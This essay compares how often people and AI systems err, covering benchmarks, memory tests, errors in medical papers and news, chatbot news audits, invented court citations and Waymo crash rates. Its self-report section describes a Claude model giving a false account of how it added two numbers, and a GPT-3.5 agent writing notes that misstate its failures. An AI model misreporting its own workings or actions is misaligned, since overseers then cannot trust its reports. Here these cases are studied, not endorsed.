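| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Carbon's row is calculated from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate. Argon's accuracy is less certain, but it cannot be much above 48 percent, because a higher accuracy would have put its net score in the top three. Whatever its accuracy, a hallucination rate of 4 percent means it gives at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions.

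Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable scores highest if the penalty is less than about half a point, Carbon if it is between that and roughly 4 points, and Argon, which is more cautious, if it is higher. These comparisons assume that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A model that adjusted to a stated threshold, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, could do well across the whole range of penalties.

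The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 20 percent. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the 40 it declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate jumps to 50 percent because the rate is a share of only the questions it didn't get right, which have fallen from 50 to 20. Wrong answers per 100 questions are a safer basis for comparison, and people can easily be scored the same way.

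Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. When it launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero, which means they were wrong almost as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later the best net score was 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates at launch, but a Claude model now has the highest accuracy and a hallucination rate of about 70 percent, so a developer's record on abstention is a poor guide to its next model.

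Artificial Analysis publishes no human baseline for these questions, so the results cannot show whether any of the three models is better than a person at declining questions it would get wrong. A fair baseline would be difficult to produce because a lawyer, for example, would have to decline most of the medical questions. The testers would need specialists in each subject, who would work without reference books and face the same penalty for a wrong answer. Even then, the scores would not show how often specialists or models err on everyday questions, because the company removes easy questions from the test.

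## Memory and self-report tests given to both people and language models

A person and a model can be wrong equally often and still make different kinds of mistakes. Geoffrey Hinton thinks they make the same kind. In a talk that Marcus transcribes in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Hinton said that hallucinations "are exactly what people do". He argued that a language model stores no text, only weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it has to rebuild every answer from them, much as people rebuild a memory from changed connections between brain cells. His example is John Dean, whose testimony was plausible given what he knew but did not match the tapes, according to *geoffrey hinton ai and our future*, a summary of Hinton's views by Stellar Moments.

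Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Hinton had criticised in the talk, replied in *Humans versus Machines* that similar mistakes can have different causes. He wrote that people misremember, lie or fail to think, whereas a model produces true and false statements by the same process of predicting likely words, and never checks the facts. He added that people rarely make things up entirely. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he said he had never met anyone who would invent such a thing except as a joke.

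Neither man's version fits all the evidence. Some patients with brain damage do make things up wholesale, and many current models can search the web before answering. Marcus's guess about the chicken is that the model may have combined details about him and Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. This supports Hinton, because people also confuse the sources of their memories. Hinton accepts that people and models learn under different conditions. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that a brain has about 100 trillion connections but only two or three billion seconds of life, whereas a large model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience. He considers this one reason to doubt that the brain learns by the same method.

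Experiments can show whether people and models make the same mistakes, but they can't easily settle whether the same underlying process produces them. An important limitation is that most memory experiments test what a model does with text in the current conversation, which it can still consult when it answers, while Hinton's argument is about what the model learned in training.

### Word lists and false statements

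Three studies gave chat models the word lists that lead people to "remember" a related word they never heard. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, and *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested mainly GPT-4.1. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models and compared them with published results from people. The table shows how often words were wrongly identified as having been on the list in each study.

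| | Related word | Other unstudied words |
|---|---|---|
| People, from data used by Hou and colleagues | 77% | 31% |
| 54 open-weight models, Hou and colleagues | 45% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1, Cao and colleagues | 11% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, de Langis and colleagues | 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B, de Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

The average for the 54 models is misleading, because only 21 of them accepted words from the list reliably more often than other words. Those 21 accepted related words about 40 percentage points more often than unrelated ones, close to the 46-point difference in people. The larger models that de Langis and colleagues tested showed almost no such effect. But the two studies used different lists and instructions, and wording alone can change a result. Across de Langis's five tasks, when one wording put either Qwen2 7B or Llama 3.1 8B at least 10 points ahead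 of the other model, a different wording reversed the lead 16 percent of the time. A score of zero is also less impressive for a model than it would be for a person, because the words were still in the conversation.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) offers better support for Hinton. It tested a retrieval model rather than a chatbot. The model turns each word into a point in a space where words of similar meaning are close together. The researchers counted a word as remembered if its point was close enough to those of the listed words. With a cut-off strict enough to exclude every unrelated word, 58 percent of the missing words still counted as remembered, compared with about 55 percent for people. The close match is partly luck, since a different cut-off would have given a different rate. But the experiment shows that storing words by meaning is enough to produce the illusion, even in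 a model that nobody trained to imitate people.

Cao and colleagues also found errors like the one about Marcus's chicken. GPT-4.1 read pairs of made-up objects and locations, then judged whether particular pairs had appeared. It recognised at least 97 percent of the pairs it had read, however often each name recurred. But it also accepted false pairs made from names it had read, 17 percent of them when each name appeared in one pair and 53 percent when each appeared in twenty. People also remember pairs less well when each item has many partners. A model summarising a long contract that repeatedly mentions the same companies might therefore attribute a real obligation to the wrong company.

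The nearest equivalent to Loftus's misleading questions is a test of groups of AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that nearly all the agents were highly vulnerable to adopting a group's false account of a checkable fact, especially on ambiguous or specialised subjects. As in the shopping-mall studies, accepting a story is different from remembering it, and we cannot tell from an agent's answer alone which has happened.

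Matic Šardi and Grega Repovš have proposed a test designed from the start for both people and models. The test, described in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (2025), a thesis proposal on a University of Vienna site, would use ambiguous or misleading cues to probe long-term memory rather than memory of a list seen minutes earlier. That would come closer to what Hinton and Marcus disagree about. Šardi and Repovš predict that models will confabulate more when prompts are vague, but the proposal contains no results.

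### Similar scores, different mistakes

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people and nine models the same ten tasks, such as repeating digits, retelling a story and answering questions about a map from memory. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored almost perfectly. People could repeat about seven digits on average, whereas every model could repeat twenty, even when told to imitate a person.

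The researchers then limited each model to four short notes on what it had read and made it answer from those notes alone. They chose four because people can hold about four items in mind at once. The limit brought the models' scores much closer to people's on short lists, but the results were less consistent for longer passages.

Even then, the models made different mistakes than people. When people got a list of digits wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55 percent of the time. For models reminded that human memory is limited, the figure was 87 percent, often because they repeated the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models restricted to four notes often dropped the end of the list. After one wrong digit, people also got the next one wrong 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the reminded models and 94 percent for those with notes.

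CogBattery found similar differences across its 13 tasks, which cover memory, attention, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and confidence. The 54 models repeated nine digits correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people, but reversed three digits correctly only 61 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people. Another task asks for a colour while showing a colour name that may conflict with it, such as "red" with the label blue. When the two conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent and the models' fell from 93 to 56 percent. Reporting only that both groups did worse would omit how much larger the models' drop was.

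Larger models' results were not consistently closer to people's. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters performed almost like people on the colour task. But in a task that asks whether a letter matches the one two places earlier, they wrongly reported a match far more often than people did. The gap was 35 points, compared with 26 for all 54 models. In a third task, the nine did better than people, never responding to a signal they were meant to ignore, whereas people did so 21 percent of the time.

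Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions of the tasks, which often removed time pressure, so some of the differences between people and models may come from the format. They tested no closed models such as GPT or Claude, and 51 of the 54 models had to answer without reasoning first. The other three were the only models that beat people at telling true matches from near misses in the letter task, so some of the models' weaknesses may disappear when they can reason before answering.

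Training can also remove a human-like error. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) describes tests in which OpenAI's models answered trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. As the models grew, they gave that answer more often, but the later ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. A comparison of human and machine errors therefore holds only for the models tested.

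### What models say about their own workings

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the computations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which gives the right answer but was not the method it had used.

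The result resembles choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make. In both cases, researchers know enough about the real cause to reject the explanation. But researchers cannot estimate an error rate from a single addition problem, and a person who adds quickly might also describe the method they learned at school instead of the one they used.

Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could report on their internal states. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, identified the concept about 20 percent of the time.

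*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar test, a machine version of source monitoring, for models that process images. The researchers injected the pattern for an object and asked the model to list separately what was in the picture and what they had injected. With the standard instructions, the model correctly separated the two in about 35 percent of trials but listed the injected object as visible in 23 percent. When the researchers removed one sentence that distinguished thoughts from images, correct reports fell to 10 percent and the model listed the injected object as visible in 65 percent. Asking about the injected object first reduced correct reports to zero.

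The model never reported an injection in 62 trials without one, so its reports contained some real information. But people who rely on such reports need to know how much they depend on the wording of the question. Human reports have this weakness too, since loaded questions changed what Loftus's participants said they had seen.

A model's stated confidence can also leave out information that its internal calculations contain. Hou and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. People's confidence scored 71 percent and the models' stated confidence scored 57 percent. The probabilities the models calculated for each answer scored 76 percent in the 41 models for which the researchers had enough data, and 71 percent in a wider group of 48. Developers who want to know when an answer is doubtful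 may therefore learn more from these probabilities than from asking the model.

False accounts can do more damage when a model acts on them later. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old records of a GPT-3.5 agent that wrote itself a note after each failed attempt at a simulated household task. In 16 of the 50 tasks that produced notes, the agent kept writing nearly the same note, and none of its 121 notes on those tasks named the right object. When its task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, it wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave.

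The researchers had chosen those 16 tasks because the notes were repetitive, so zero out of 121 is not a typical rate. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object every time but solved only two of the 16 tasks, which suggests that false notes were not the main obstacle. When software gave the original agent a list of the actions that had failed, 86 percent of its notes named the right object. Developers can also give other agents an automatic record of what happened instead of relying on the agents' own accounts.

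### Whether the kind of error matters

People build checks around the mistakes they expect. Suppose a clerk and a model each copy 1,000 phone numbers and get 100 wrong, and a web form rejects any number of the wrong length. If their mistakes followed the patterns in Wang's digit test, the form would catch 45 of the clerk's errors but only 13 of the model's, leaving 55 wrong numbers from the clerk and 87 from the model. The model could make only about 63 errors before the check if it were to leave no more than the clerk. This example only illustrates the effect of a check, since ordinary models copy digits far better than this.

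Unfamiliar errors are also hard to anticipate. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models classic optical illusions and then altered versions in which the usual answer was wrong. The models often repeated the usual answer, although people could easily see the change. A reviewer who had seen a model answer the original correctly would have little reason to expect it to fail on the altered picture. The cause also varied between models. GPT-5 seemed to let a remembered answer override the picture, while Qwen models seemed to have trouble processing the picture itself.

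Models also have trouble anticipating people's errors. Wang and colleagues asked models which of two documents people would remember better, and the best model was right only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Huff and Ulakci (2025) found that ChatGPT models were worse than people at predicting which sentences people would remember (*Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*). A model that writes safety instructions could therefore misjudge which steps a worker will forget.

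If two systems cause the same harm after every check, it doesn't matter which one errs more like a person. A patient who receives the wrong dose is no better off because a tired nurse might have made the same mistake. But most tests count errors before anyone has checked the work, so the clerk and the model would get equal scores even though the model left 32 more wrong numbers. A hospital or company deciding whether to introduce a system also rarely has outcome data, so it has to predict which errors its staff will catch.

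Unfamiliar errors can also be an advantage, because reviewers tend to miss mistakes they would have made themselves. A model that made the same mistakes as people would therefore give a poor second opinion. The models in the 2025 trivia experiment helped people because the models and the people were unsure about different questions. A hospital could measure both effects by testing the model together with the staff who will check its work and counting the errors that remain.

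## Factual errors in documents written by people and by AI

Researchers have counted errors in psychological tests and also in documents that people write for a living, such as scientific papers and news stories. Writing these documents is much closer to what people now ask of chatbots than repeating digits is, and the documents contain more errors than most readers would guess.

### Misquoted sources in medical papers

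Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 "quotations", meaning any claims credited to a source, against the sources themselves. They estimate that 16.9 percent of quotations are wrong in some way. About half of those, or 8.0 percent of all quotations, are major errors, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. For example, one paper made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited a source that never mentioned the syndrome. In a typical minor error, a paper gave the number of patients as 42 when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

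Ten years earlier, the same researchers had reported a higher total error rate of 25.4 percent, with major errors at 11.9 percent, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The rates differ because of how errors were counted, not because medical writers became more careful. The earlier review mostly divided errors by the number of references in a paper's list, and authors cite the average reference about 1.6 times. If a paper cites 100 references 156 times and makes 25 errors, its error rate is 25 percent per reference but 16 percent per quotation. Recalculated per quotation, the older studies give 17.0 percent, and the rate shows no trend since the 1980s. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, which also counted per quotation, found a rate of 14.5 percent.

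Error rates vary widely around the average, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent. Most of the quotations come from peer-reviewed articles, so these errors remained after reviewers and editors had read the text. A chatbot's answer usually reaches its reader without such a check. A fair test would compare a chatbot's answer with an author's first draft, or a published paper with AI text that an editor has corrected.

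### Errors reported by people in the news

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota took 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis newspapers, mailed them to people named in the stories, and asked what was wrong. The replies reported errors in 46 percent of the stories. Other researchers have used his method since. Jonathan Stray, a journalist and computer scientist, lists eight audits up to 2005, in which the share of stories with reported errors ranged from 41 to 61 percent.

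Scott Maier ran the largest of these audits, in which people reviewed 3,287 stories from 14 American newspapers. They reported at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or a misquotation, in 48 percent of the stories. The share rises to 61 percent when "subjective" errors, such as exaggeration or missing information, are also counted. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012), Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated the study and found factual errors in 60 percent of Swiss stories and 52 percent of Italian ones, though only 15 percent of the Italians they contacted replied.

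Most of the errors were small. American sources rated the factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale where 7 is a major error. They reported being misquoted in 21 percent of stories, but a name being wrong in only 3 percent.

These audits rely on one person's word about whether a story is accurate. Reporters often insist that their stories were right, and someone who complains of being misquoted may, like John Dean, be misremembering what was said. But people also can't spot errors in the parts of a story they know nothing about. An Irish team cited by Porlezza and colleagues checked 54 newspaper items itself and found errors in 29 of them (54 percent). The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the high error rates are not just due to oversensitive interviewees.

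Newspapers rarely correct these errors. According to Slate, another of Maier's studies found 1,220 stories with factual errors, and the papers had printed corrections for 23 of them.

### Audits of chatbots

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest international audits of AI answers about the news. For the audit, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 percent, most often with sourcing (31 percent). Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers.

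The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers, and the rates for the four assistants differed by a few percentage points. Outdated facts were a common cause. Three assistants named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and one of them gave the date of his death in the same answer. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant problem with it, and some quotations were invented.

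Errors are still common in newer audits, but the chatbots rank differently from one audit to another. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the company Forum AI asked chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30 percent of answers contained at least one verifiable factual error, with ChatGPT at 9 percent, Gemini at 25, Claude at 41 and Grok at 43. But when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false claims in August 2025, Claude did best, repeating a falsehood in 10 percent of its answers, compared with 40 percent for ChatGPT (Euronews, 2025). The models had changed by 2026, but the tasks were also different, and a chatbot that is good at rejecting hoaxes can still get dates wrong.

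NewsGuard (2025) also reported that chatbots gave false answers to an average of 35 percent of questions, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The EBU notes that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero over the same year. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26 percent (18 ÷ 69) to 35 percent, so roughly half of the increase came from chatbots answering questions they would once have declined. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28 percent for 11 chatbots.

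The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that it had recorded 39 major errors by Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT over five months. This count shows that the problem persists, but it can't be turned into an error rate without the number of questions asked. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a more systematic test that Full Fact has begun, in which staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots gave outdated figures or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A few contradicted their own earlier answers, which would not have been found by asking each question only once.

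### Why these rates don't settle the comparison

| Who wrote it | What counted as an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of medical papers | The source does not support the claim | 8% of quotations |
| American newspaper reporters | Any factual error reported by a source | 48% of stories |
| American newspaper reporters | A misquotation reported by a source | 21% of stories |
| Four AI assistants (EBU) | A significant accuracy problem | 20% of answers |
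| Four AI assistants (EBU) | A significant problem with a direct quotation | 12% of answers with one |
| Four chatbots (Forum AI) | Any verifiable factual error | 30% of answers |

The 30 percent figure for chatbots and the 48 percent figure for newspaper stories are not directly comparable, so the lower figure doesn't show that chatbots are more accurate. A newspaper story may contain many more facts than a chatbot's answer, which gives it more chances to be wrong. The reporter also had to find things out by interviewing people, whereas the chatbots could draw on stories that reporters had already written. The two rows on misquotation describe different tasks too, because a reporter may be working from hurried notes, while an AI assistant can copy the words from a web page.

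The graders also differed. The EBU's journalists knew they were grading AI and work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, which could have made them strict. Graders can also be too lenient. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that as tasks became denser, people evaluating chatbots' answers relied more on fluency and neat structure, and so missed well-written errors.

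Only a few studies have given people and AI the same research or writing task and scored both the same way, and their results are mixed. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison on about 200 questions of American law. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent for accuracy, sources and presentation combined, while lawyers working without AI scored 69 percent.

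Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested an AI system and a group of biologists on biology questions whose answers were buried in research papers. Both could search the literature and decline to answer. Out of every 100 questions, the system got about 66 right and 11 wrong, and the biologists got about 68 right and 24 wrong. The system was better at declining to answer when it had not found the answer.

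Summaries gave the opposite result. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared AI summaries of medical articles with human experts' summaries of the same articles. The AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of claiming more than the study had shown, for example by turning "the drug helped these patients" into "the drug helps patients".

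All three studies tested models that are now more than a year old, and the biology system was a specialised tool rather than an ordinary chatbot. The studies support the claim that some AI systems make fewer errors than specialists on some research questions, but not Amodei's broader suspicion that models hallucinate less than people, which still has little direct evidence.

### Invented court cases

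In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The judge, who fined them $5,000, called the situation unprecedented, but similar cases soon became common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material in filings. The database passed 500 entries in November 2025 and has continued to grow.

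As with the DNA exonerations, nobody knows the total number of cases, because courts don't record how many filings lawyers and unrepresented litigants prepare with AI. A case enters the database only if somebody looks up the citation, finds nothing and brings it to a judge who writes about it. One entry may involve one false citation or dozens. The count could therefore be growing because more people use AI or because judges have become more suspicious, even if models are inventing fewer cases per filing than before.

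Measuring an error rate requires a fixed set of questions. In the 2024 study *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal queries to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found that the tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. But their definition of hallucination included any answer that was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so most of these errors are closer to misquoting a real case than to inventing one.

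The difference matters because people misquote real sources far more often than they invent sources. Medical authors make a major error in about 8 percent of quotations. Lawyers have an incentive to stretch precedents and may do no better, though this is a guess. Nobody seems to have measured how often people invent sources. The medical reviews don't provide a rate because Jergas and Baethge excluded references that the checkers could not trace, which would have included any invented ones. The judge's surprise in 2023 suggests that the rate in law was close to zero.

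A parity standard that pooled all citation errors would hide the difference between misstating a case and inventing one. Suppose lawyers misstate 8 of every 100 cases they cite and invent none, while an AI tool misstates 4 and invents 3. The tool would pass the pooled standard, with 7 errors to the lawyers' 8, but courts would have to look for three decisions that do not exist. It would fail a standard applied to each kind of error separately because of the invented cases.

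Invented cases are much easier to catch than misstated precedents. Software can look up every citation in a legal database before a lawyer files the brief, but finding a misstatement requires reading the decision. A court can reasonably demand no invented citations at all, without using human error rates as a baseline.

### TruthfulQA and weak human baselines

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test that is still cited, compares people and models on 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Many of the questions were selected by trying candidates on GPT-3 and discarding most of those it got right, so the gap was partly due to how the questions were chosen.

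The 58 percent figure can't be applied to current models, which are many generations newer. A high score today wouldn't prove much either, because the questions and answers have been online for five years and models may have learned them in training. Recent falsehoods make a better test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia since December 2025. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the headline, but they were compared with search engines, and no people took the test.

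When a benchmark includes people, their score may reflect how the testers recruited them more than human ability. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In the paper that introduced it, crowd workers paid through a website scored 34.5 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the estimate for experts was about 90 percent. A model that scored 60 percent was therefore far better than the crowd workers but far worse than the estimate for experts.

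Experts can score below their ability through carelessness. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got only 34 percent, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. But a search engine makes a large difference on ordinary factual questions, so a model that can search the web should not be compared with people who can't.

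It is harder to judge whether the human baseline should include time limits. In Maier's newspaper audit, the people interviewed blamed deadline pressure for about 19 percent of the faulty American stories. Reporters would presumably have made fewer errors with another day, but they don't usually get one. The baseline should include the deadline if an editor wants to know whether AI could replace work done on deadline, but not if the question is how accurate people can be.

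Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Researchers who rechecked a sample of MMLU in 2024 estimated that about 6.5 percent of its questions had errors, such as a wrong or ambiguous answer. They found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined. On these questions, a model that had memorised the key would outscore an expert who knew the subject perfectly. When people and models both score above 90 percent, the share of faulty questions can be larger than the difference between their scores.

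## Crash records of driverless cars and human drivers

Driving avoids several of these problems. Researchers can tell whether a crash injured someone without an answer key, and miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure. American police have recorded crashes for decades, and the federal government publishes estimates of how far people drive in each urban area. Driving therefore probably has the most developed human baseline of any task AI now performs. But researchers still have to decide which roads, crashes and drivers to include, and two teams' estimates of the human injury rate in San Francisco differ by a factor of five.

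Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those places. Its published rates imply about 182 such crashes, compared with 1,023 expected for human drivers. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95 percent fewer that killed or seriously injured someone.

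### Building a human crash rate

Comparisons of crash rates can mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet's record includes every crash involving one of its own cars, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet of exactly average cars look more than 70 percent worse than human drivers.

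The human miles also have to come from similar roads. Waymo takes police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles. The resulting human rate is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be a poor baseline for either city. The match is still incomplete because Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, for example, and crash rates are higher late at night.

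The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Correcting for this means dividing the reported number by 0.68, which raises the human crash rate by 47 percent. Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles includes this correction. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower, rather than 82 percent lower.

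Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and other drivers seem to cause most of the serious ones. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 another road user hit it from another direction. Blame was mixed or unclear in four, and in two nobody hit the Waymo. These accounts come from Waymo's own reports. Even impartial accounts would not justify dropping the 72 crashes in which someone else ran into the Waymo from a comparison with human drivers, because the human baseline also includes crashes in which drivers were hit while waiting at red lights.

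Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault for both driverless cars and human drivers, because a driver's insurer pays other people mainly when the driver is liable. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

A car can also cause a crash without touching anything. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. Police records also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule applies to human drivers, but the comparison misses some of the harm caused by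 cars that stop in the wrong place.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the driverless total instead of adding estimated crashes to the human total. It did this because companies have to report contacts that most drivers would ignore. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of them, or 22 percent.

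Of those 159 crashes, 64 occurred during about 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars with no human driver. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

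The comparison depends heavily on a subjective judgement about which crashes a person would report. Driverless Waymos had 372 of the 736 crashes in the sample. Counting all 372 would give about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83 percent higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure a person would report gives 0.5, which is 88 percent lower. Including the 39 "maybe" cases was therefore cautious. The researchers also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68 percent of the crashes coded "yes", 42 percent of those coded "maybe" and 16 percent of those coded "no".

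The results vary by city:

| | Waymo, crashes per million miles (IIHS) | People, crashes per million miles (IIHS) | Difference (IIHS) | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 84% lower |
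| All areas | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 82% lower |

Waymo's total also includes Atlanta. In the IIHS total, Waymo and human drivers split their miles differently among the cities, but this barely affects the result. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives an overall difference of 67 percent.

The Austin result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate instead of 3 percent higher, so the result is not evidence that its cars drive worse there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin. Its figures imply about 11 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 68 for human drivers.

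The smaller advantage in San Francisco is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes are reported to the police. The IIHS baseline also covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and has 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's gives more weight to the places where its cars drive and has 6.71. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.87, so most of the gap between the baselines must come from the choice of area and other differences in method. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 64 percent lower than the corrected figure, which is still a large advantage but smaller than the 90 percent it reports.

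### Who chooses the baseline

Critics have reason to be wary of a company that picks its own measures. The charts on Waymo's safety page cover crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and readers have to download the comparisons for minor crashes. Waymo says that severe crashes matter more for safety and that people often don't report minor ones. Both reasons are plausible, but the charts show only outcomes on which Waymo does very well.

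The accuracy of a safety slogan also depends on the measure used. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo describes its cars as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits crashes with serious injuries, which the company then put at 94 percent fewer, or about one-seventeenth of the human rate. The human rate is between five and six times Waymo's for all injury crashes, and about three times for the crashes in the IIHS study.

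Waymo's main reply is that outsiders can check its work. It publishes its mileage and a list of crashes, and the IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion with a different human baseline. They still depended on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, and two of them had helped Waymo researchers write recommendations for studies of this kind. Their study is strong evidence that the advantage does not come from Waymo's adjustments, but they did not audit the underlying records.

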